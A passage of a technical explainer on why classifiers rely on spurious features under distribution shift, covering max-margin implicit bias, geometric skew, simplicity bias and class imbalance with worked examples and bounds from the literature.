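# Geometric and Statistical Skews in Training Data and Why Neural Networks Fail Under Distribution Shift

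## Spurious features and the puzzle of easy tasks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Most methods for training classifiers (programs that assign a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph) assume there is no such difference. When there is one, accuracy often falls, sometimes steeply, even if the model did well on held-out examples from the original data. Researchers call accuracy on the changed data out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

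*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. In a collection of cow and camel photographs, most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A network trained on these pictures fails on cows on a sandy beach, because labeling green backgrounds "cow" and beige ones "camel" was enough to get nearly all of the training set right. A harsher test puts every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

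The failure in that thought experiment also happens in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but tagged a cow on a beach as "water", "beach" and "seashore". Their main experiment used motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A network trained on pictures from ten sites misidentified 19% of animal images from those sites and 41% from new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at the training sites. Background therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, since a new site also brings new lighting and camera angles.

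Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had tighter control because they chose the backgrounds themselves. They pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network fitted every training image and averaged 97.3% accuracy at test time, but its worst-group accuracy, measured on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. On celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the correlated attribute, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

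### Features, groups and ordinary training

An invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, has the same relation to the label in training and testing. A spurious feature, such as the background, is correlated with the label in training but may not be in testing. Below, x_inv denotes the invariant features, x_sp the spurious feature, and y the label, which is either +1 or −1.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, defined spurious features more exactly. Let h* be the classifier whose worst error is smallest across the whole family of distributions it might face. The features h* uses are invariant, and all others are spurious. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the family. Grass may be a good sign of a cow for a camera bolted to one barn, but it becomes spurious if the classifier must also work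 under conditions that break the link.

The spurious feature splits the training set into a majority group, where it agrees with the label (cows on grass, camels on sand), and a minority group, where it disagrees. The correlation level p is the fraction of training examples in the majority group. At p = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at p = 1 the minority group is empty.

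Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the training examples, whatever their source, and looks for the classifier h with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(y·h(x))

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss function ℓ is large when the classifier's score h(x) has the wrong sign and small when it has the right one. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in the photographs from one country and 90% in those from another. The change in the percentage is a hint that grass is not part of being a cow, and, as Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out, a learner that pools the two collections, as ERM does, loses this hint. Their remedy keeps the sources separate. The more basic question here is why ERM relies on the grass at all.

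### Margins, and where gradient descent ends up

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total, h(x) = w·x + b. The product y·h(x) is positive when the prediction matches the label y. If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and many choices of weights usually do so.

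The max-margin classifier is a particular one among them. It is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm ‖w‖ (the Euclidean length of the weight vector) that scores every training example at least 1 on the correct side:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The distance from the boundary to the nearest point, called the margin, is 1/‖w‖ for this classifier. A larger norm therefore means a narrower gap between the classes and points that are harder to separate. The max-margin norm of a set of points is the norm of the max-margin classifier on that set.

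Nothing in ERM asks for a wide margin, yet gradient descent supplies one. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. The two usual losses, with u = y·h(x), are the exponential loss e^(−u) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)). For large u they are almost equal, and neither ever reaches zero. Once every example is on the correct side, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so they grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predictions, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the direction goes. On linearly separable data, from any starting point and with a small enough step size,

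w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps, ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that becomes negligible next to log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Suppose the weight vector's direction has nearly settled and only its length g is still growing. An example at distance m from the boundary then adds a term of size e^(−gm) to the gradient. At g = 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 2. Soon only the nearest examples, the support vectors, noticeably move the weights, and the weight vector becomes a positive combination of them, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution.

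Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. The gap in direction shrinks like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) proved that rough alignment can come far earlier than that rate suggests, but the guarantee does not extend to arbitrarily close alignment. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that convergence to the max-margin direction holds for a broad family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and breaks down for heavier tails. If a programmer adds the constant b in the usual way, as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² in the limit, which is not quite the problem stated above.

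The choice of optimiser can also change which solution training approaches. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists later proofs that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, and gradient descent with momentum converge in the same direction as plain gradient descent. Adam, another popular optimiser, can behave differently. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) studied Adam with a small positive stability constant, which keeps its updates from dividing by zero. They gave conditions under which Adam first nearly maximises a margin that measures the weight vector by its largest entry, and approaches the maximum Euclidean margin only much later. Results about gradient descent therefore don't automatically apply to networks trained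 with Adam.

### Two earlier explanations

Before 2020 there were broadly two accounts of why a classifier would use a spurious feature. Each is correct about the cases it describes.

One account starts from noise. If the invariant feature only partly determines the label, the spurious feature adds information, and a learner that wants the highest accuracy on the training distribution ought to use it. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrated this with two Gaussian features. Given the label y, the invariant feature has mean y and variance σ_inv², and during training the spurious feature has mean y and variance σ_sp². Comparing the likelihood of the two labels gives the most accurate possible rule:

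predict the sign of x_inv/σ_inv² + x_sp/σ_sp².

The weight on the spurious feature is never zero. Take σ_inv = 1 and σ_sp = 2, so that the spurious feature, the background, is the noisier signal. The invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, and the best combination of the two gives 86.8%. If the spurious feature reverses at test time, the combination's accuracy drops to 74.9%. Compared with using the invariant feature alone, the combination gains under three points of ordinary accuracy and loses about nine points under the shift. (The paper's appendix prints σ where the calculation gives σ², but this doesn't affect the argument.)

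Much of the literature has this structure. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X₁ produces Y with noise of variance σ², and Y produces an effect X₂ with noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on both puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. With σ² = 10, the effect gets ten elevenths of the weight, even though its relation to Y may change. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, simulated invariant features with noise variance 100 and spurious features with noise variance 1. Making the model larger raised the error on the worst group only when the majority fraction and the relative clarity of the spurious signal were both high. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature,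 so some reliance can help as long as the distribution does not change.

The noise account explains a classifier's reliance on the background only when the invariant feature is noisy. In the Gaussian example, as σ_inv shrinks to zero, the best rule becomes the sign of x_inv alone and ignores the background. Shape likewise determines whether an animal is a cow or a waterbird, whatever the background. A defender of the account could answer that this is true only for an observer who can read shape perfectly, which a network trained on a few thousand photographs cannot do. That reply is reasonable for bird photographs, so it is useful to look at artificial tasks in which the invariant feature is clearly sufficient.

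The other account is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature first or most. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the two classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, needs four.

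They then built datasets in which a simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, and shuffled one kind or the other across test examples to see which the network used. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex ones. They also tested images that stacked a handwritten digit (zero or one) on top of a photograph (car or truck). Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% when given only the photographs.

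If backgrounds are simpler than shapes, this result explains a good deal. But it applies only when the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one, and it does not explain why a network would use the spurious feature when a straight boundary through the invariant feature already separates the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues also object that such models typically make the spurious feature fully predictive, whereas real backgrounds are misleading in the minority group. The objection about straight boundaries stands, but the one about predictiveness is weaker than it looks. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on the simple feature alone even though it could support only 95% accuracy and the complex features could support 100%.

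### Five constraints that make a task easy

To find out whether classifiers fail for any other reason, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of easy-to-learn tasks by five constraints. Each constraint rules out one cause of failure, and for each they built a small task that violates only that constraint and makes a classifier fail.

1. The invariant features predict the label perfectly in every distribution of the family. This rules out the noise account above. For linear classifiers it also disposes of simplicity bias, since h* must itself be linear and make no errors.

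2. The invariant features have the same distribution in training and testing. Without this, a test can simply be harder. Suppose the true boundary is at x_inv = −0.5, but the training examples all sit at 2y or 3y. The max-margin boundary falls at 0. If the test examples sit at −0.5 + 0.1y, every positive example lands at −0.4 and gets the wrong label, with no spurious feature involved.

3. Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones. Once it is settled that the picture shows a camel, the background gives no further information about the exact shape of the camel. If instead x_inv + x_sp = 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, the max-margin boundary runs parallel to those two lines and weights both features equally, even though x_inv would do by itself.

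4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes only two values in training, −B and +B. A large collection of weak cues can otherwise add up to a strong one. With 10,000 background coordinates, each agreeing with the label a little over 60% of the time, their sum separates the training set with high probability. The bound in the paper then puts the norm of the spurious weights at ten times the invariant weight or more.

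5. The input presents the invariant and spurious features separately, unmixed. Suppose the classifier receives x_inv and the sum x_inv + x_sp, with x_inv = y and x_sp either −0.5 or +0.5. Both inputs always have the sign of y, so the max-margin classifier uses both, with weights 0.8 and 0.4. Its score is 1.2y + 0.4x_sp, and a spurious value of more than 3 in the wrong direction overturns the prediction. (A pure rotation of the two features would do no harm, because the learning methods in question give the same result on rotated data.)

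Real data break several of these constraints at once. The second looks especially unrealistic, since the cows in a new country may well be of another breed. The paper argues that breaking a constraint only makes failure easier to produce, so a failure that occurs even when all five hold must have another cause. This argument is sound, but it can establish only that another mechanism exists, not how much of the failure on any real dataset is due to it.

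### The four-point dataset

The simplest easy-to-learn task has two features. The invariant feature, x_inv, equals the label y. The spurious feature equals yB with probability p and −yB with probability 1 − p. All the data then lie on four points, {−1, +1} × {−B, +B}, which correspond to cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

The max-margin classifier for it takes a few lines to work out. Scoring each of the four points at least 1 on the correct side requires

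w_inv ≥ 1 + B·|w_sp| + |b|.

Any weight on the background, positive or negative, requires a larger weight on shape. The classifier with the smallest norm therefore has w_inv = 1, w_sp = 0 and b = 0. Its boundary is the vertical line x_inv = 0, so its predictions don't depend on the background and remain correct however the background changes at test time.

The correlation level p does not appear in this calculation, because the max-margin problem depends on which points occur, not how often. The solution is therefore the same at p = 0.5 and at p = 0.999, as long as the data contain at least one minority example. It changes only at p = 1, when no minority examples remain, and the weights become 1/(1 + B²) on shape and B/(1 + B²) on background. For B = 1, the background's share of the weight on this dataset jumps from zero to one half when p reaches 1.

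Real classifiers do not behave like this. The bird photographs had a minority group in training, and the network fitted all of it, yet it misclassified two in five images from its worst group at test time. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same failure in a task much closer to the theory. They split images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and passed each image through 50,000 fixed random features, enough to make the training set linearly separable. They then added one spurious feature, −100 or +100, about a tenth the size of the rest of the input, and reversed its relation to the label at test time. As p rose from 0.5 towards 1, the max-margin classifier's OOD accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden drop at the end.

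One can quibble about how easy this task is, because a separable training set is a weaker condition than an invariant feature that classifies every image correctly. But the network's nonlinearity does not explain the failure, since the classifier is linear in its features, and neither does unfinished training, since the classifier is the max-margin one. Shah and colleagues had judged the linear setting too simple to reproduce the brittleness of real networks because max-margin classifiers are, in their view, inherently robust, but the max-margin classifier here was brittle.

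The four points must therefore lack something that the digits have. In real images, unlike on the four points, fitting more examples by shape alone takes a larger weight norm. And even where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, as it does on the four points, training stops long before reaching that classifier.

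## How geometric skew tilts the largest-margin boundary

In the four-point example, all cows on grass are identical, so adding more of them doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Photographs differ, and each new one can lie closer to the other class than any before it. The boundary then has to pass through a narrower gap, which requires a larger weight norm.

To measure this, let S be the training set, with majority group S_maj and minority group S_min. For any subset T of S, let v(T) be the smallest-norm weight vector that fits T with the invariant features alone:

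minimise ‖w_inv‖² subject to y·(w_inv·x_inv + b) ≥ 1 for every example in T.

Because the constant b is free, ‖v(T)‖ is the max-margin norm of T with the spurious feature left out, and 1/‖v(T)‖ is the margin that the invariant features provide by themselves. Adding an example to T adds a constraint, so the norm can never fall as T grows. But it can stay level, and on the four points it stays at 1 however large T grows. The argument below depends on the norm rising.

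Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on the digit task. They computed 50,000 random features for each image by multiplying its 784 pixel values by Gaussian random numbers and setting negative results to zero (ReLU). The max-margin norm on these features, without the spurious feature, rose with the number of training images, across training sets of up to 6,400 images.

They found the same rise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used only the first two classes, because splitting all ten into two groups of five, as they had with the digits, gave poor accuracy even on ordinary test images.

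The paper takes the rise as given and derives the failure from it. Its only explanation for the rise is a brief guess that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

### Two ways to fit the training set

If the norm rises with the number of examples, a small minority group is cheap to fit by shape and the whole training set is expensive. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap geometric skew. The ratio

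κ = ‖v(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖

measures it. Since S_min is part of S, κ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means a severe skew, and a value of 1 means none.

One way to fit all the data is to use shape alone, at a norm of ‖v(S)‖. The alternative starts with a weight of 1/B on the background. Every majority example then scores 1 from its background, however odd the animal's shape. Every minority example scores −1 from its background and needs 2 from its shape to reach a total of 1. Doubling v(S_min) supplies that. As long as v(S_min) doesn't push any majority example towards the wrong side, the result fits everything, and its squared norm is

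4‖v(S_min)‖² + 1/B².

When κ is well under one half and B is not too small, this is less than ‖v(S)‖², so the max-margin classifier cannot use shape alone. Grass is enough to identify most of the cows, including the strangely shaped ones, so the classifier needs shape only for the few cows on sand.

Sagawa and colleagues had compared norms in a similar way for their simulation with noisy invariant features. In one step of their proof, they built a classifier that ignores the invariant feature, fits the majority through the spurious feature, and memorises the minority through random noise in the remaining inputs. In the argument of Nagarajan and colleagues, the classifier instead fits the minority through the invariant features, so the argument also covers tasks in which those features are perfectly reliable.

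### A worked example

Let B = 2, with majority examples at (y, 2y) and minority examples at (5y, −2y). The first coordinate is the invariant feature (shape) and the second is the spurious one. The invariant feature always has the sign of the label, so it alone classifies every example correctly. But the minority examples are five times as far from the boundary x_inv = 0 as the majority examples.

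The positive and negative examples mirror each other, so b = 0, and two requirements remain:

w_inv + 2w_sp ≥ 1 for the majority,

5w_inv − 2w_sp ≥ 1 for the minority.

With w_sp = 0, the majority requires w_inv = 1, which gives a norm of 1. The smallest norm comes from meeting both requirements exactly. Adding the two equations gives 6w_inv = 2, so the weights are (1/3, 1/3) and the norm is √2/3, about 0.47. The boundary is then the diagonal x_inv + x_sp = 0 instead of a vertical line.

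This classifier labels every training example correctly, but it misclassifies an ordinary majority animal moved to the other background. The moved animal is at (1, −2) and its true label is +1, but its score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

Moving the minority examples in to (y, −2y) changes only their distance from the boundary. This restores the four-point dataset, so the max-margin weights are (1, 0) and changing the background never causes an error.

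The first version of the example can satisfy the third constraint on easy tasks, which makes shape independent of background once the label is known. The constraint applies to the distribution the data come from, and a small sample can look quite different from that distribution. Suppose that one animal in ten is at distance 1 and the others are at distance 5, whatever the background. Among 500 majority animals, some will almost certainly be at distance 1. With only five minority animals, there is a 59% chance that none is at distance 1. With fifty, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A single minority animal at distance 1 is enough to bring the weights back to (1, 0).

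Geometric skew therefore depends on the number of minority examples as well as their share of the data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a toy model of this kind, in which the true margin of the invariant feature is 0.1. The margin within the minority group is wider in small samples and shrinks toward 0.1 as the sample grows. In a model this simple, enough data would remove the skew at any correlation level below 1. It is less clear how much data that would take with 50,000 features.

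### Bounds on the spurious weight

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every easy-to-learn task. The background adds B·w_sp to the score of each majority example and subtracts it from the score of each minority example. Switching an animal's background changes its score by 2B·w_sp, so a majority example that scored exactly 1 in training is misclassified once B·w_sp exceeds one half.

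For B = 1, the main text of the paper gives the result informally as

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The exact version needs one more definition, because fitting the minority group must not come at the majority's expense. Let ṽ(S_min) be the smallest-norm vector on the invariant features that scores every minority example at least 1 and every majority example at least 0. Its norm is at least that of v(S_min), and on the digits and photographs the two were nearly equal. Write κ̃ for ‖ṽ(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖. The proof in the appendix then gives

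1 − 2√(κ̃² + 1/(4B²‖v(S)‖²)) ≤ B·w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The proof of the lower bound runs as follows.

1. Build a cheap classifier that uses the background. Give the invariant features the weights 2ṽ(S_min), with the constant doubled to match, and give the background the weight 1/B. Minority examples score at least 2 − 1 = 1, and majority examples at least 0 + 1 = 1. The norm is √(4‖ṽ(S_min)‖² + 1/B²), and the max-margin norm cannot exceed it. (The paper builds this classifier at norm 1 and rescales it afterwards.)

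2. Find the least that the max-margin classifier could cost. The background adds at most B·|w_sp| to any score. If that is less than 1, the invariant part must score at least 1 − B·|w_sp| on every example by itself, which takes a norm of at least (1 − B·|w_sp|)·‖v(S)‖. If it is 1 or more, the size of w_sp already satisfies the bound.

3. Combine the two. The norm in step 2 cannot exceed the one in step 1, so (1 − B·|w_sp|)·‖v(S)‖ ≤ √(4‖ṽ(S_min)‖² + 1/B²). Dividing by ‖v(S)‖ and rearranging gives the lower bound, but only for the absolute value of w_sp.

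4. Rule out a negative weight. If w_sp were negative, the background would lower the majority's scores, and the invariant part would have to score more than 1 on the whole majority group. That would take a norm above ‖v(S_maj)‖. It is impossible if the cheap classifier from step 1 has a norm of at most ‖v(S_maj)‖, so the lower bound carries this as a condition. Roughly, the minority must be less than half as costly to fit as the majority.

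The proof of the upper bound is shorter. Whatever the sign of w_sp, the background subtracts B·|w_sp| from the scores of one of the two groups, so the invariant part must score at least 1 + B·|w_sp| on that group. If the minority can be fit with a smaller norm than the majority, this requires a norm of at least (1 + B·|w_sp|)·‖v(S_min)‖. Shape alone fits all the data with a norm of ‖v(S)‖, so the max-margin norm is no larger than that. Therefore (1 + B·|w_sp|)·‖v(S_min)‖ ≤ ‖v(S)‖, and dividing by ‖v(S_min)‖ gives B·|w_sp| ≤ 1/κ − 1. A single weight also cannot be larger than the norm of the whole vector, so B·|w_sp| ≤ B·‖v(S)‖.

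The paper states the lower bound in two other forms, neither of which quite matches the proof. The informal version has κ under the root where the proof has κ̃², and it omits the second term. The formal statement in the appendix keeps the second term but also omits the square. Omitting the square only weakens the bound, since the ratio is at most 1, but omitting the second term can make it false. For example, with B = 1 and no minority group, κ is 0 and the informal version requires a spurious weight of at least 1, but the weight on the four-point dataset at p = 1 is one half. The bound from the proof is 0 in that case, which is correct but uninformative.

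In the worked example, κ and κ̃ are both 1/5 and ‖v(S)‖ is 1. The lower bound on B·w_sp is 1 − 2√(0.04 + 0.0625) = 0.36, and the upper bound is 5 − 1 = 4, which the second ceiling lowers to 2. The true value is 0.67. Without the square, the lower bound would be slightly negative and therefore uninformative.

The same calculation works for other positions of the minority group. If its examples are at distance m from the line x_inv = 0, then κ = 1/m, and B·w_sp = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) for m up to 9. For larger m, the minority no longer constrains the classifier, and B·w_sp stays at 0.8.

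| Distance of the minority, m | κ | Lower bound | B·w_sp | 1/κ − 1 | Score of (1, −2), true label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 4 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 8 | −0.60 |

The spurious weight grows steadily as the minority group moves away from the boundary, and errors start once the minority is more than three times as far from it as the majority. The proven bounds are much looser than the true values, and Nagarajan and colleagues write that they kept the proof simple and did not try to tighten them.

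The theorem still implies that, when B·‖v(S)‖ is large, B·w_sp exceeds one half if κ̃ is below about 1/4, so the majority examples nearest the boundary are misclassified when their background changes. If κ is above 2/3, B·w_sp is less than one half, and every training example would still be classified correctly if its background changed. Between these thresholds, the theorem doesn't determine whether B·w_sp exceeds one half.

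The upper bound can stay above zero even when the two groups are equal in size (p = 0.5), although the paper reads it as showing that reliance on the spurious feature disappears at that point. κ compares the minority with the whole training set, which is then twice as large, so κ can still be below 1. The bound reaches zero only when the minority is as hard to fit as the full set. One way to ensure this is to give the two groups identical invariant features.

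### How large the spurious feature has to be

The second term under the root, 1/(4B²‖v(S)‖²), depends on the size of the spurious feature. Since 1/‖v(S)‖ is the margin that the invariant features provide, B·‖v(S)‖ is the size of the spurious feature divided by that margin. The lower bound is informative only if this ratio is fairly large. The classifier needs a very large weight to use a tiny background feature. When the invariant margin is wide, small weights on shape are already enough, so using the background can reduce the weight norm only slightly.

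In the worked example, B·w_sp is 0.67 for any B above about 1.4, but falls to 0.01 when B is 0.1. The skew in the invariant features is equally strong in both cases, but a background this faint has little effect on the boundary. In the digit experiment, the spurious feature was about a tenth the length of the rest of the input. It could still matter because its effect depends on its size relative to the margin, which can be much smaller than the inputs.

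Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derived a more general form of this dependence on scale. They described the data in coordinates that have equal variance in every direction (a transformation called whitening) and rewrote the squared norm of a classifier in terms of its weights v_k there:

‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the original data along direction k. Directions with a large variance are therefore cheap to use. A background that takes the values ±B about equally often has variance close to B², and the price of a unit of score through it is about 1/B, the same figure as in the first step of the proof.

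Holstege and colleagues call this preference a simplicity bias. They consider a feature simple if it has a large variance, whereas Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces of the boundary.

They also tested the effect of scale in a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority group, and a spurious feature five times as large as the invariant one. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature. After whitening, accuracy on shifted test data was nearly perfect, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. The scale of the features therefore caused much of the failure in this simulation, although the invariant feature also carried a little noise, so this was not strictly an easy-to-learn task.

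### The digit and photograph tests

The theorem explains why OOD accuracy on the digits fell gradually as the correlation level p rose. Raising p shrinks the minority group, and a smaller group can be fit with a smaller weight norm, so κ falls and the lower bound on the spurious weight rises. In the four-point example, κ stays at 1 until the last minority example disappears, so the spurious weight jumps only at p = 1.

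Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same test on the two classes of CIFAR-10, and accuracy dropped in much the same way.

Both experiments support only the direction of the theorem's prediction, because the paper plots the rising norms and falling accuracies separately and does not compare the classifier's spurious weight with the bounds at each value of p. The theorem does predict this kind of failure when the norm rises and the minority group is small. The norm also rose in the paper's obesity data, which contain no images.

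### Distance from initialisation as a stand-in for networks

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. A nonlinear network has no margin in the same well-defined sense, so Nagarajan and colleagues used a proxy for the norm, the distance the weights move from their random initial values before the network fits the training set.

The distance from zero would be a worse choice because it would mostly reflect the network's size rather than what the network had to learn. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that even in an untrained network, this distance grows with the network's width.

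Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, had already measured how far weights move from initialisation, though for another purpose. They trained five-layer networks, each layer 1,024 units wide, on handwritten digits until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4, where m is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data moved the weights at least two and a half times as far. Over the same range, test error on ordinary digits fell roughly as 1/m^0.43. A growing norm therefore doesn't indicate a bad classifier as long as the distribution stays the same. The distance also grew with a squared-error loss, under which the weights don't grow without bound, so the effect isn't specific to logistic-type losses.

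This exponent allows a rough calculation if we assume that linear max-margin norms also grow as m^0.4, which nobody has shown, and that B is large and κ̃ is close to κ. Then κ = (1 − p)^0.4. At p = 0.5, κ is 0.76 and the lower bound on B·w_sp is uninformative. At p = 0.9, κ is 0.40 and the bound is 0.20. At p = 0.99, κ is 0.16 and the bound is 0.68. The bound passes one half at p of about 0.97. Failure may well begin earlier, given how loose the bounds were in the worked example, but the calculation shows how a stronger correlation can produce a steadily larger spurious weight when the norm keeps rising with m.

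In their own experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the distance grew with the amount of data for a three-layer network on the two-class digit task. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 20-layer residual network (an image network with connections that skip layers) using Adam and a learning rate that shrank over time, and the distance levelled off after a point. They attributed this to the shrinking learning rate, which limits how far the weights can move. With stochastic gradient descent at a fixed rate, the distance again grew with the amount of data, though some runs got stuck at 99% training accuracy, and for those the paper reports the distance at the final epoch.

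This explanation is plausible, but it means that the proxy depends on the training recipe as well as the data, whereas the max-margin norm depends only on the data. The network measurements are consistent with geometric skew but are much weaker evidence for it than the linear measurements.

### Fitting the minority through noise

A later theorem raises a question about what counts as fitting the minority "with invariant features". In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied data in which the invariant feature is exactly y, as on the four points, the spurious feature is +B or −B, and the remaining inputs are Gaussian noise. If only the invariant feature is used, this data has no geometric skew, because fitting any number of examples takes a norm of exactly 1.

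A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features, with B = 10 and p = 0.9, fitted the training set perfectly. When the correlation was reversed in the test data (p = 0.1), its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time for the majority group and 30% for the minority.

Slow training could explain some of that, but their theorem concerns the max-margin classifier itself. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of features and k the size of the minority group. The theorem assumes that

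- n is large enough, and k is less than a tenth of n,
- d is at least a constant times k·log(3n),
- B is larger than a constant times √(d/k).

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), B·w_sp is greater than w_inv, so the background outweighs the perfect feature and accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance.

The proof again compares norms, this time showing that the classifier can fit the minority at a low norm by using noise. Each example has its own random noise vector. Suppose the classifier's noise weights are the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's score then rises in proportion to d, because its own vector is part of the sum, while a majority example's score shifts only by a random amount of order √d. With enough noise features, the classifier can therefore memorise the minority while barely changing the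 majority's scores, and use the background to classify the majority at a low norm.

This agrees with the mechanism of Nagarajan and colleagues if the noise features count among the features available for fitting the minority. Fitting many examples then takes a larger weight norm than fitting a few, so the skew reappears. By the strict definition, though, noise isn't an invariant feature, because the ideal classifier h* doesn't use it.

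The same doubt applies to the digit experiment. Its 50,000 random features all come from the image, but a classifier with that many features can also fit chance details of individual images. Some of the rise in ‖v(S)‖ may therefore come from memorising more images, not only from separating harder shapes. The bounds hold in both cases because they depend only on the norms, but a small κ may mean either that the minority animals are easy to recognise by shape or just that there are few enough of them to memorise.

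Having many more features than examples makes memorising easier, but Puli and colleagues proved that the failure can also occur with fewer features than examples, provided the minority group is small enough.

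## Class imbalance and the tails of the data

Nagarajan and colleagues guessed that the max-margin norm rises with the amount of data because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. They did not work out for which distributions this happens, so we cannot tell from their theory alone when the lower bound on the spurious weight is above zero. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) filled this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

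People who train classifiers on unequal classes or groups often get their best results by subsampling, which means discarding examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest one. Textbook learning theory doesn't explain why this works. Its standard bounds cover the worst classifier that fits the training set, and more classifiers fit a smaller set, so discarding examples can only make the bounds worse.

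### One feature and two unequal classes

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The max-margin boundary runs midway between the convex hulls of the two classes, where they are closest. With a single feature, each hull is an interval, and the boundary is halfway between the highest point of the negative class and the lowest point of the positive class. No other points affect it.

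How far these extreme points lie from the centre of their class depends on how many points there are. Let F(x) be the probability that a random draw is at most x. The tail function

U(n) = F⁻¹(1 − 1/n)

is the value that one draw in n exceeds on average, which makes it a good guide to the largest of n draws. Here it is for a Gaussian and a uniform distribution, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

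| Number of draws, n | U(n), Gaussian | U(n), uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.73 |

The Gaussian keeps reaching further out, while the uniform distribution ends at 1.73 and has almost got there after 100 draws.

Suppose two Gaussian classes have standard deviation 1, with 10,000 negative examples centred at −4 and 100 positive examples centred at +4. The large class typically reaches up to −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the small class reaches down to 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The boundary midway between these extremes is at about +0.70, so it has shifted from zero toward the small class. New examples of the small class fall on the wrong side 0.048% of the time, compared with 0.003% for a boundary at zero, so the imbalance multiplies the small class's error rate by about 15.

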